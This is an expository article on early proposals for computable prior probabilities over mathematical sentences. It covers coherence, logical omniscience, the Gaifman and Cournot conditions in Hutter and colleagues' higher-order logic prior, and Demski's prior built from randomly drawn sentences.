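# Early proposals for computable priors over mathematical sentences, 2012 to 2015

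## What does it mean to give a mathematical sentence a probability?

A prior over mathematical sentences assigns a probability of being true, between 0 and 1, to every sentence of a formal language, including those that nobody can prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory deals with things that could turn out in more than one way, such as dice and weather. The sentence "There are infinitely many primes" could not have been false, so its probability has to measure what somebody knows. Logicians began assigning probabilities to formal sentences in the middle of the twentieth century. Between 2012 and 2015 a few researchers, most of them computer scientists or mathematicians, returned to the idea and added the requirement that a computer be able to calculate the probabilities, or at least get closer and closer to them.

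*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the problem with the 10^100th digit of pi. Nobody has the computing power to find it, but most people asked to bet would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. They would do so even though the digit is not random and no theorem supports the figure (whether the digits of pi are evenly distributed is an open problem). Mathematicians make more precise judgements of the same kind. If N is a very large number that nobody has tested for divisors, the prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that N is prime, or roughly 1 in 230 when N is near 10^100.

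A reasoner may know a programming language and a program written in it, but not know what the program outputs. Researchers call this condition logical uncertainty. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, give this example in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

### Sentences, theories and models

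Assigning probabilities to mathematical claims requires a precisely defined set of claims, usually the sentences of first-order logic. These sentences are built from variables, names, function symbols and predicates, combined using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". For example, "for all x, x + 0 = x" is a sentence, but "x + 3 = 7" is not, because it is neither true nor false until x is given a value.

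A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms, and the base theory is the one to whose axioms a prior assigns probability 1. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check any proof, so a program can also print the theorems of PA one after another forever. No program can decide, for every sentence, whether it has a proof in PA. A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms.

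A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are a model of PA, but PA has other models. These "nonstandard" models contain all the ordinary numbers and also elements larger than all of them. A sentence is provable from a theory's axioms exactly when it is true in every model of the theory.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published the incompleteness theorems. In the form used here, they show that any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable. One such sentence for PA is "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms", which expresses PA's consistency. If the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so is this sentence, but PA does not prove it. The sentence is false in some nonstandard models, where an element larger than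 every ordinary number satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1".

Some mathematical sentences, such as "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7", can be settled from the axioms, but only with more computation than anyone can carry out. Others, such as "PA is consistent", cannot be settled from the axioms at all. Anyone who assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences meets both kinds, but the standard definition allows uncertainty only about the second.

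### Coherent assignments

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, give a compact version of that definition. An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to sentences is coherent with respect to a base theory if

1. P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of the base theory, and
2. P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever it is a theorem that φ and ψ are not both true.

The other familiar laws follow. Since "φ or not-φ" is a theorem, and φ and not-φ are never both true, P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ are never both true, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) equals the probability of "φ or not-ψ". That probability is at most 1, so P(φ) ≤ 1 − P(not-ψ) = P(ψ). A consequence is therefore at least as probable as the sentence that implies it, and equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, starts from four rules and Yuan from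 three, but both sets of rules allow the same assignments once the axioms count as certain.

These rules can also be described in terms of completions, and the later proposals rely mostly on this description. A completion of the base theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains the base theory and, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. It therefore answers every question that can be stated in the language. A coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over completions.

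A toy language shows why. Let it have only two atomic sentences, A and B, and let the base theory have the single axiom "A implies B". Two sentences allow four combinations of true and false. The axiom forbids A true with B false, so three completions remain, and the values of P(A) and P(B) fix how much weight each one carries:

| Completion | Its weight | If P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.7 | If P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.3 |
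|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | P(A) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| not-A, B | P(B) − P(A) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| not-A, not-B | 1 − P(B) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If A has probability 0.3 and its consequence B has probability 0.7, the weights on the completions form a probability distribution. The probability of any compound sentence is then the total weight of the completions that contain it. For instance, "A or not-B" gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Swapping the two values makes A more probable than its consequence B, so one completion would need a negative weight and the assignment is incoherent.

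The same thing happens in the language of arithmetic, except that there are infinitely many sentences and uncountably many completions, too many to give each its own weight. We can still list the sentences and decide in order whether each is true or false, so that the consistent choices form a branching tree. A coherent P determines how the probability that reaches a fork divides between the branches, and this defines a probability measure on the infinite paths, which are the completions. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the general theorem to a 1964 paper by the logician Haim Gaifman. Yuan states it with models in place of completions, so that P(φ) is the chance that φ holds in a randomly chosen model. The two statements agree because the sentences true in a model make up a completion, and every completion has a model.

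### Logical omniscience

The first condition for coherence is that every theorem has probability 1, however long its shortest proof. When a program halts, a record of its run amounts to a proof of its output, because each step follows from the one before by a rule that PA can express. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a coherent assignment must give probability 1 to the true output of every program that halts. For the 10^100th digit of pi, it must give 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the nine others, so the sensible answer of 1/10 for each is incoherent.

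Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner already knows all consequences of what it believes. Real people fall short of it even in finite calculations. Demski repeats Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century French scholar, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, a claim not disproved until 1903. Combined with what Mersenne believed about multiplication, that belief implies 0 = 1, so no coherent assignment of probabilities describes his state of mind.

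The usual argument for coherence has the same gap. This argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, says that a coherent reasoner never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A reasoner who holds the incoherent values in the last column of the table will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true, and will sell for 0.30 a ticket worth 1 if B is true, for a net cost of 0.40. If A and B are both true or both false, the tickets cancel and the reasoner has lost 0.40. If only B is true, the loss is 1.40. The reasoner would profit only if A were true and B false, which the axiom excludes. But suppose that "A implies B" is a theorem with a proof a billion pages long. The reasoner cannot see what is wrong with the bets, and only a bookmaker who somehow had the proof would know that the reasoner is certain to lose. Yuan considers protection against every such bookmaker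 much too strong a demand on anyone who is not logically omniscient.

A coherent assignment over PA can still represent doubt about which completion is the right one. For example, it can give the consistency of PA a probability of 0.9. If the reasoner later accepts that sentence as a new axiom, ordinary conditioning removes the models in which it fails and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Yuan points out, however, that mathematicians mostly change their minds by thinking longer and proving something that already followed from their axioms. A coherent assignment cannot represent this kind of change, because it gave the theorem probability 1 from the start.

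The researchers of 2012 to 2015 mostly kept coherence as a description of where reasoning should end up. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reading a coherent assignment as the state of someone who has thought forever, proved everything provable, refuted everything refutable, and put consistent probabilities on the remaining sentences. On that reading, using a coherent prior means choosing an end state and then finding a procedure that moves towards it, and the procedure can be poor even when the end state is good.

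### Computable, approximable, and two classes of sentence

An assignment is computable if some program, given any sentence and margin of error, always halts with a value within that margin of the sentence's probability. The coherent assignment in the toy language is computable because a program can check which of the three completions contain a sentence and add up their weights. No computable assignment over PA is coherent, so the proposals are designed to meet weaker conditions.

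They ask that the assignment be approximable, or limit-computable. This means that a program produces a sequence of guesses for each sentence, and the guesses converge to the right value, with no known bound on the error at any stage. For an example, take the function that gives 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every other sentence. At stage n, let the program look through the first n proofs on a list of all proofs and print 1 if one of them proves the sentence, and 0 if none does. For every sentence the output settles on the correct value. But someone who has watched it print 0 a million times does not know whether the sentence is unprovable or has a proof further down the list. (This function is approximable without being coherent, since the consistency of PA and its negation both get 0.)

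How much a search of this kind can reveal depends on the form of the sentence. A Pi-1 sentence has the form "for all n, R(n)", where R is a property that a program can check for each number. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a program that tries the even numbers in turn will reach a counterexample, and checking that number gives a refutation in PA. The same holds for any false Pi-1 sentence, so a Pi-1 sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is true of the ordinary numbers. One such sentence is the consistency of PA, which states that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

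A Pi-2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m with R(n, m)". An example is the twin prime conjecture, the claim that for every n there is a prime m larger than n such that m + 2 is also prime. A Pi-2 sentence can be false without any calculation showing it, because a program that has searched a trillion steps for a suitable m for a given n may still find one on the next step. For example, "there is a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA" becomes Pi-2 if one puts an idle "for all n" in front of it. This sentence is false of the ordinary numbers, but the axioms of PA cannot refute it, so a prior that only discards contradictions will never discard it.

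### The work before 2012 and the proposals that followed

Garrabrant and colleagues date the study of probabilities on logical sentences from a 1955 paper by the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś and a 1964 paper by Gaifman. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, start instead with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose language had names and simple predicates but no quantifiers. They credit Gaifman with the step to full first-order logic, in a 1960 abstract and then the 1964 paper, and list a 1962 congress paper by Łoś as a later variant. Gaifman also tied the probability of a "for all" sentence to the probabilities of its instances, a requirement now named after him. Scott and Krauss (1966), in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, extended the theory to languages with infinitely long formulas. They open by remarking that probabilists in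 practice hardly mention the underlying sample space and talk directly about statements such as "X is at least 0".

The 1982 paper is the most developed of these, but it does not cover the problem about pi. Gaifman and Snir take a language of arithmetic and add "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate meaning that coin toss number v came up heads. All their models share the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in the empirical part. Every sentence of pure arithmetic therefore gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the framework cannot express uncertainty about Goldbach's conjecture. Another of the paper's results bears on all the later work. Gaifman and Snir call a probability dogmatic to the extent that it gives 0 to consistent sentences, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability from 0. They prove that less dogmatic probabilities are necessarily harder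 to define, which limits how undogmatic a computable prior can be.

The later proposals came in this order:

- September 2012: Hutter, Ng and colleagues, in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, asked what probability other sentences should get once some sentences have theirs. They worked in higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. They wanted a prior that agrees with deduction when all probabilities are 0 or 1, and that lets evidence confirm a universal hypothesis.
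- 2012: Demski defined a prior over first-order theories by building theories out of random sentences. His model was algorithmic probability, which predicts sequences by weighing up all the programs that could have produced them. He hoped to capture how people reason about conjectures they cannot yet prove.
- December 2013: Paul Christiano, Jeremy Hahn and others met at a MIRI workshop to look for the best coherent prior on a finite set of sentences, the ones a mathematician with limited memory can keep in mind. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, recorded what they wanted: quick approximate calculation, stable behaviour as the set grows, a minimum probability for every sentence not yet excluded, and sensible use of statistical evidence about sentences.
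- June 2014: Christiano published a report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014). He was after a tractable algorithm, and loosened the demand for logical consistency to suit a reasoner with bounded resources, while trying to keep useful inference and correct updating on evidence.
- January 2015: Soares and Fallenstein surveyed the field for MIRI and judged that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed.
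- 2015: Scott Garrabrant, in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, presented a version of Demski's prior that he, Fallenstein and Demski had worked out the year before. It draws random programs in place of random sentences. They wanted approximations that pick up patterns among sentences before the proofs turn up.

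## How did Hutter and colleagues build probabilities for higher-order logic?

Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther came to the subject from artificial intelligence. They wanted programs that could store structured knowledge about the world, some of it uncertain, and reason from it. Deduction can settle a new sentence only if the stored sentences are certain and imply either it or its negation. The four researchers looked for a method that also works when the stored sentences are uncertain or leave the new one undecided.

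In higher-order logic, a function can take another function as its input. Hutter and colleagues use a version that Alonzo Church published in 1940, which sorts expressions into types. One type contains the truth values, another contains the individuals, and for any two types there is a type of functions from one to the other. A property is then a function from individuals to truth values. For example, "is even" sends 4 to true and 5 to false.

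Hutter and colleagues chose higher-order logic for practical reasons. It is close to how mathematicians ordinarily write, so a description of a situation usually translates into it easily. A probability density is itself a function, so a theory in higher-order logic can mention densities and calculate with them. *Probabilistic reasoning in a classical logic* (Ng and Lloyd, 2009) had already put probabilities inside sentences in this way. The 2012 paper attaches probabilities to the sentences from outside, and Hutter and colleagues hoped to combine the two approaches.

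Most of their theorems would hold in any logic with the compactness property, meaning that a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. Church's logic has this property under Leon Henkin's 1950 interpretation, in which a function type may contain only some of the possible functions.

The abstract lists six wishes. The authors wanted a probability distribution that

1. agrees with the knowledge already stored,
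2. allows a consistent procedure for inference,
3. gives the same answers as deductive logic when the probabilities are all 0 or 1,
4. allows inductive reasoning in the Bayesian manner, by conditioning on evidence,
5. permits learning in the limit, as evidence keeps coming in, and
6. lets evidence confirm universal hypotheses such as "all ravens are black".

Ordinary coherence is nearly enough to secure the first three. The others depend on how the distribution treats "for all", and most of the paper deals with that.

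### Objects without names

Hutter and colleagues define a probability on sentences as a coherent assignment P with an empty base theory, so coherence requires probability 1 only for sentences that are true in every model. Even the axioms for the natural numbers are added later, as knowledge that the user assigns probability 1.

As in the first-order case, each such P corresponds to a probability measure over models if the language has countably many symbols. The proof uses compactness. A probability measure must be countably additive, which means that if a sequence of sets shrinks until no model belongs to all of them, their probabilities must fall to 0. If each sentence in a sequence implies the one before and no model satisfies them all, then by compactness one of the sentences has no model, so it and every later sentence have probability 0.

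Some of these models contain objects that no expression in the language can name. Hutter and colleagues give an example with the natural numbers, a symbol for "the next number" and a property B. They add nonstandard numbers to the ordinary ones and let B hold everywhere except at one nonstandard number. Then B(0), B(1), B(2) and all the other instances are true in the model, but "for all n, B(n)" is false because B fails at a number that no expression names.

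To exclude such cases, Hutter and colleagues define a separating model. A model is separating if, whenever two function expressions r and s without free variables stand for different functions in the model, the language has an expression t, also without free variables, on which r and s give different values. In particular, r can be a property φ and s the property that is true of everything. So if "for all x, φ(x)" is false in a separating model, φ fails for some object that has a name.

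Compactness does not carry over to separating models. The sentences B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, together with "not all n have B", show why. Any finite number of them have a separating model, in which B fails at some larger number. All of them together have none, because every number with a name has B. Restricting attention to separating models therefore takes an extra condition on P, and the Gaifman condition does the job. In the paper's form it applies to two functions r and s:

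P(r = s) = the greatest lower bound of P(r(t₁) = s(t₁) and … and r(tₙ) = s(tₙ)),

where t₁, …, tₙ runs over all finite sets of names. In higher-order logic "for all x, φ(x)" simply abbreviates the claim that φ and the always-true property are the same function. So the condition also covers "for all": the probability of a universal sentence is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of its instances. Hutter and colleagues prove that P satisfies the condition exactly when the non-separating models have total probability 0.

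Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove a related result for first-order languages. If every object in every allowed model has a name, then every coherent assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition. They also show a drawback in arithmetic, where the condition forces every sentence to have probability 0 or 1 once the Peano axioms are certain.

The condition depends on which objects the language can name. Church's logic usually includes a description operator, which turns a property into a name for the one thing that has it. With that operator, "the number that lacks B" would name the nonstandard exception in the example above, and the model would become separating for numbers. Checking B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on through the ordinary numbers would then no longer cover every named object, so it could not confirm a universal claim about the numbers.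 Hutter and colleagues left the operator out, pointing out that anything it expresses can also be expressed without it in a longer sentence.

### Room for every possibility

The other condition is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who wrote on probability in 1843. Under his principle, an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Equivalently, anything that can happen must have a probability above zero. Gaifman and Snir had proposed much the same condition under the name "non-dogmatic".

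Hutter and colleagues distinguish two versions of the Cournot condition. P is Cournot if every sentence with a separating model has a probability above 0, and strongly Cournot if every sentence with a model does. The strong version can contradict the Gaifman condition.

A language with one name, a, and one property, p, is enough to show this. The sentence "a has p, and something lacks p" is true in a model with two objects, where a names one of them and only that one has p. Under the Gaifman condition, the sentence's probability must equal the probability that a has p and some *named* thing lacks it. Since a is the only named thing, it would have to both have p and lack it, so the probability is 0. A strongly Cournot P would give the sentence a probability above 0, so no P over this language can satisfy both conditions. The plain Cournot condition does not create this conflict, because the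 sentence has no separating model.

### When checking instances is enough

The paper's Theorem 27 shows why the authors wanted the two conditions together. Let t₁, t₂, … list the names of the objects in question. A universal sentence implies each of its instances, so conditioning on the first n of them gives

P(for all x, φ(x) | φ(t₁) and … and φ(tₙ)) = P(for all x, φ(x)) / P(φ(t₁) and … and φ(tₙ)).

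As n grows, the numerator stays fixed and the denominator never increases. The ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is not 0 and the denominator tends to the numerator. In that case, Hutter and colleagues say that P can confirm the hypothesis.

A simple prior shows the effect. It gives probability 1/2 to B holding for every number, and 1/2 to a fair coin deciding, separately for each number, whether B holds. The universal claim starts with probability 1/2, because infinitely many tosses have probability 0 of all coming up heads. The first n instances are all true with probability 1/2 + (1/2) × 2⁻ⁿ, so given those n instances, the universal claim has probability 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

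| True instances so far | "B holds of every number" | "The next number has B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |

With coins alone, both columns would stay where they began, at 0 and 1/2. Hutter and colleagues apply that prior to the puzzle of the black ravens. However many black ravens an observer has seen, the chance that the next one is black stays at 1/2, and the observer remains certain that a raven of another colour exists. The prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, but it gives "all ravens are black" probability 0 from the start.

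Confirmation can also fail when the universal claim starts with a probability well above 0. For example, a prior can assign 1/2 to "B holds of every number" and 1/2 to a model in which B fails only at a nonstandard number. Every instance of B at a standard number then has probability 1, so observing instances leaves the universal claim at 1/2. This prior violates the Gaifman condition.

The first part of the theorem deals with one hypothesis at a time. By the second part, P can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if P is both Gaifman and Cournot. Given the two conditions, confirmation follows from the ratio. For the converse, Hutter and colleagues note that any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence "for all x, ψ and x = x". A prior that can confirm every universal hypothesis with a separating model must therefore assign a probability above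 0 to every sentence with a separating model, which is the Cournot condition.

The Gaifman condition follows directly for universal sentences that have a separating model. If "for all x, φ(x)" has no separating model, φ must fail for some named object t in some separating model. Hutter and colleagues then apply the first result to "for all x, φ(x) or not-φ(t)", which does have a separating model, and subtract the probability of not-φ(t).

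The half-and-half prior can confirm the hypothesis it was designed for, but not similar ones. Suppose that B fails at 3. Only the coin-flip half of the prior remains, and it gives "B holds of every number except 3" probability 0. A million further successes would not raise that probability. The Cournot condition is meant to give every such hypothesis a positive probability from the start.

### A prior made of chosen models

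Does any P meet both conditions? Theorem 40 answers yes for every language with countably many symbols, and the proof is a recipe:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model, as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
2. For each χᵢ, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give the i-th chosen model the mass 1/(i(i+1)), adding the masses together if the same model comes up more than once.
4. Let P(φ) be the total mass of the chosen models in which φ is true.

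The i-th model has mass 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), so the first m masses sum to 1 − 1/(m+1) and the whole series sums to 1. P is Cournot because χᵢ is true in the i-th model and so has probability at least 1/(i(i+1)). P is Gaifman because every model with positive mass is separating. If one starts instead from all sentences that have a model, and chooses any model for each, the same construction gives a strongly Cournot probability.

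The construction leaves open the order in which sentences are listed and the choice of model for a sentence that has many. The order matters because the first sentence on the list gets a probability of at least 1/2, whereas the thousandth is guaranteed only 1/1,001,000. Every version eventually confirms true universal hypotheses, but the theorem puts no bound on how many instances that takes. Hutter and colleagues call these good priors "at least asymptotically".

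Their treatment of the Monty Hall problem shows how much the choice of prior matters in a small case. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. To get the familiar result that switching wins two times in three, Hutter and colleagues have to add by hand the requirements that the prior treat the doors alike and make the contestant's first pick independent of where the prize is.

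### One sentence at a time

Theorem 52 describes all probabilities on sentences at once, by means of the same kind of branching tree that represents completions, with the sentences listed as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A node at depth n stands for one combination of answers to the first n sentences. To each node attach a weight, subject to these rules:

- no weight is negative, and the weights at each depth add up to 1;
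- a node's weight equals the sum of the weights of its two children;
- a combination that has no model gets weight 0.

Any such weighting defines a probability on sentences, in which P(φₙ) is the total weight of the nodes at depth n where φₙ is true. Conversely, every probability on sentences comes from such a weighting.

For example, let φ₁ be "B(0)" and φ₂ be "for all n, B(n)". Suppose the first split gives B(0) a weight of 0.6 and its negation 0.4. No model satisfies both not-B(0) and "for all n, B(n)", so the whole 0.4 must go to the child where the universal claim is false. The 0.6 can be divided in any proportion, and an even split gives the universal claim a probability of 0.3.

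On the tree, P is strongly Cournot if every combination with a model has a weight above 0, and Cournot if every combination with a separating model does. For the Gaifman condition, Hutter and colleagues give only a sufficient rule and call a full description a major open problem. Under their rule, whenever a branch makes a universal claim false, the next question on that branch is about a possible counterexample, and all the branch's weight goes to the answer that confirms it. In the example, the branch where B(0) is true and the universal claim is false has weight 0.3. The next question there might be whether B(1) is true, and the whole 0.3 would go to "no".

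This guarantees a named counterexample but violates the Cournot condition. The conjunction "B(0), B(1), and not all numbers have B" now has weight 0, although it is true in a separating model where B first fails at 2.

Hutter and colleagues fix this by mixing probabilities. They prove in Theorem 50 that P is Cournot exactly when it is a weighted sum of probabilities P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where every weight is above 0 and each Pᵢ gives probability 1 to χᵢ, the i-th sentence with a separating model. So they build one tree for each χᵢ, put χᵢ at its root with weight 1, and extend the tree by the counterexample rule. Each tree gives a Gaifman probability, and the weighted sum of them all is both Gaifman and Cournot. Unlike the recipe in Theorem 40, this one never requires picking out a particular model.

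If a simpler tree branches only on instances, such as B(0), B(1) and B(2), and splits the weight evenly each time, the instances are again independent fair coin flips. Hutter and colleagues found no simple local rule for dividing the weights that would let P confirm all universal hypotheses. They conclude that a good prior has to include sentences with quantifiers from the start, even if it is only used to predict whether the next raven is black.

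### Adding what is already known

A prior that is Gaifman and Cournot knows nothing about birds or electrons. Call it Q, and suppose that the user has probabilities for a finite number of sentences φ₁, …, φₙ. Many assignments may agree with those figures. The authors choose the P that departs least from Q, and measure the departure by relative entropy. For the combinations of answers to a finite list of sentences, this is the sum of

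P(combination) × log( P(combination) / Q(combination) ).

It is 0 if P and Q agree on all the combinations, and it never decreases when sentences are added to the list. The relative entropy of P with respect to Q is its limit as the list grows to include every sentence.

The total divides into two parts. One measures how far P and Q differ over the 2ⁿ combinations of the known sentences, and the other how far they differ inside each combination. The user's knowledge says nothing about the inside, so the second part can be 0, and the solution has the form

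P(φ) = the sum, over all combinations c, of P(c) × Q(φ | c).

Each known sentence has a factor. The weight P(c) is the prior weight of the combination c multiplied by the factors of the known sentences true in c, then rescaled so that the weights total 1. The factors must give each known sentence its required probability.

Suppose Q gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations of truth values for two unrelated sentences A and B, and the user wants P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.7. The factors are 3/7 for A and 7/3 for B. The new weights are 0.21 for both true, 0.09 for A alone, 0.49 for B alone and 0.21 for neither. A and B remain independent, as they were under Q, because the user specified nothing about how they are related.

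If all the known sentences have probability 1, only one combination has nonzero probability, and the formula becomes ordinary conditioning: P(φ) = Q(φ | φ₁ and … and φₙ). Logical consequences of the known sentences then get probability 1 and sentences that contradict them get 0, which satisfies the third wish. In the raven example, conditioning a prior that is both Gaifman and Cournot on n black ravens gives "all ravens are black" a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.

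This works only if the user's figures are consistent with one another. By the paper's criterion, the figures extend to a probability on all sentences exactly when a set of linear equations has a solution. The unknowns are the weights of the 2ⁿ combinations, which must be non-negative, add up to 1, reproduce the given figures, and be zero for combinations that have no model. A quicker test is to check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences never add up to more than the probability of a sentence they all imply. This test is necessary but not sufficient in general. If A and B each have probability 0.3 and "A or B" has 0.9, the figures pass the test because A and B do not exclude each other, but they are inconsistent because the probability of "A or B" cannot exceed 0.6.

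Hutter and colleagues prove that the test is sufficient if the sentences form a hierarchy and every sentence that has no model gets probability 0. In a hierarchy, any two sentences either exclude each other or one implies the other. For example, "it is a raven" implies "it is a bird" and excludes "it is a fish".

### The steps no program can carry out

The tree takes the sentences in order and assigns a probability to each. Hutter and colleagues say that it is not an algorithm, because satisfiability is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell for every sentence whether it has a model. Applying the rules requires this information at every node, since a combination without a model must get weight 0.

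A search through all proofs provides a partial check, because it will eventually derive a contradiction from any combination that has no model. Demski's prior, which rejects random sentences that contradict earlier ones, relies on this kind of search. It is harder to check for separating models. For example, "a has p, and something lacks p" contains no contradiction, so the search would never exclude it, though the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0.

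Theorem 40 requires still more, because after finding which sentences have separating models, one has to choose a model for each and then determine whether any given sentence is true in it. The mixture of trees removes the choice of models, but one must still know which combinations have separating models. The relative entropy method starts from Q's values for all 2ⁿ combinations, so one cannot carry it out exactly without already having Q.

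In their outlook, Hutter and colleagues consider having a calculus, even an incomplete one, for telling which sentences have separating models. The rest of the computation would then be finite for any given question. Finding the probabilities of a few sentences to within an error ε would take only enough trees for the remaining weights to sum to less than ε, each continued down to the last sentence of interest. With weights 1/(i(i+1)), an error below 0.01 takes 100 trees. The computation may still be infeasible, since a tree that reaches the fortieth sentence has up to 2⁴⁰ nodes at that depth, or about a trillion. When a new question arrives, Hutter and colleagues advise extending the existing trees, because starting again with different choices each time could spoil the limit.

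They also sketch an agent that uses the whole scheme. It starts with a hierarchy of background sentences, forms P from an approximate Q, records an observation every second, and evaluates the hypothesis that every raven it will ever see is black. They call this agent fictitious because many of its operations are incomputable, and they conclude that the main challenge ahead is to find reasonable approximation schemes.

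Hutter and colleagues published the journal version in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in March 2013. It has had a modest following, with seven Scopus citations listed on the research portal of the Australian National University, where Hutter and Lloyd worked. The approximation problem was still open in 2026, when Mercier and colleagues returned to Gaifman and Snir's first-order framework and looked for the least complex prior that a language with arithmetic allows. They wrote that the literature still had no fully satisfying framework for studying computable priors over such languages.

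## How does Demski's prior generate random theories?

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability*, presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it turns up in the theory. Demski's method works with sentences alone, whereas Hutter and colleagues built their prior from models that somebody has to choose, or from trees that require knowing which sentences have separating models.

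### From strings of bits to sentences

Demski began with an existing prior over strings of bits, usually called the universal prior or M. M(x) is the chance that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when its input is an endless stream of random bits. A universal computer can imitate any other computer if the right code precedes its input. If some 50-bit program makes the universal computer print x, the random stream starts with that program with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so M(x) is at least 2⁻⁵⁰. Strings with short programs therefore get high probabilities.

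M is popular because it does nearly as well as any computable distribution. For every computable distribution Q over bit sequences, there is a constant α > 0 such that M(x) > αQ(x) for all strings x. M therefore needs at most a fixed number of extra bits of evidence to support any conclusion that Q supports.

To apply M to mathematics, one could number the sentences and let the n-th bit be 1 if sentence n is true. A reasoner who accepts some sentences would condition M on their bits and read off the probabilities of the rest. Demski gives two reasons why this fails. First, if sentence 40 is A and sentence 57 is not-A, conditioning on bit 40 being 1 still leaves some probability that bit 57 is also 1, because nothing in M connects the bits to what the sentences mean. Second, for the same reason, conditioning on A does not give probability 1 to the consequences of A.

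The other problem is the order of the output. The programs behind M write their bits from left to right, but a program that derives the consequences of some axioms lists them in the order it finds their proofs, so it may reach bit 58 long before bit 57.

In *prior over assertions*, a message to an online discussion group, Demski (2009) had already compared a set of axioms to a program that never halts but has a "self-destruct" command. The axioms keep yielding consequences, and if one of these is a contradiction, all the earlier output must be discarded.

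Demski also preferred logic to programs as a way of storing beliefs. A theory consists of separate sentences, so one can examine a single belief. One can also reason from any sentence to any other, whereas a program runs in one direction. In a blog post, *Progress in Logical Priors*, Demski (2013) recalls that he had hoped to show a real difference between the two. While writing the paper, he realised that a program-like representation could have the same features, and he played that argument down.

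### Drawing sentences and rejecting contradictions

Demski's prior builds theories from sentences generated by a random grammar. At each step the grammar produces, with fixed probabilities, an equation, a predicate with its arguments, a negation, an "and", an "or", a "for all" or a "there exists", and it fills in the parts in the same way. The language has infinitely many symbols, numbered p₁, p₂, p₃, ..., so the grammar must also generate the numbers. Demski suggests giving each of the ten digits, and the end of the number, a probability of 1/11. A particular one-digit number then has probability 1/121, and a particular two-digit number has probability 1/1331.

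Longer sentences take more choices and are rarer. The chance of drawing a sentence S is its length weight w(S), and the draws are independent of one another. The process then goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence from the grammar.
3. If the sentence contradicts itself or the sentences already on the list, discard it. Otherwise add it to the list.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

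P(S) is the probability that S appears on the list at some point.

Suppose the first six draws are p, "q or r", not-p, not-q, not-r and r. The process keeps p and "q or r", and discards not-p. It keeps not-q, which together with "q or r" implies r, so it discards not-r and keeps r. Hahn describes a version that skips sentences like r, which already follow from the list. This shortens the list without changing which sentences the process rejects.

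No program can carry out step 3 exactly. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later forum post, describes the true prior as using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop. Demski's program replaces the oracle with longer and longer searches for contradictions, and its estimates converge to P.

### Why the probabilities are coherent

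Theorem 1 of the paper states that P obeys the laws of probability and respects logical implication. The proof depends on a fact about repeated draws. If a sentence has weight w, the chance that n draws in a row all miss it is (1 − w)ⁿ, which falls to 0 as n grows. With probability 1, then, every sentence comes up again and again, however long the process has already been running. The infinite list that results has three properties:

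- It contains no contradiction. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences from the list, and the process would have rejected the last of them to arrive.
- It contains every consequence of its sentences. Suppose the sentences kept so far imply B. When B next comes up, the process could reject it only if the list implied not-B. The list would then imply both B and not-B, which the first property rules out.
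- For every sentence A, it contains A or not-A. If the process rejects A, the list at that moment implies not-A, so not-A will appear later by the second property.

The resulting list is therefore a completion, and the process defines a probability distribution over completions, so P is coherent. The process never ends, but it decides any given sentence after a finite number of draws.

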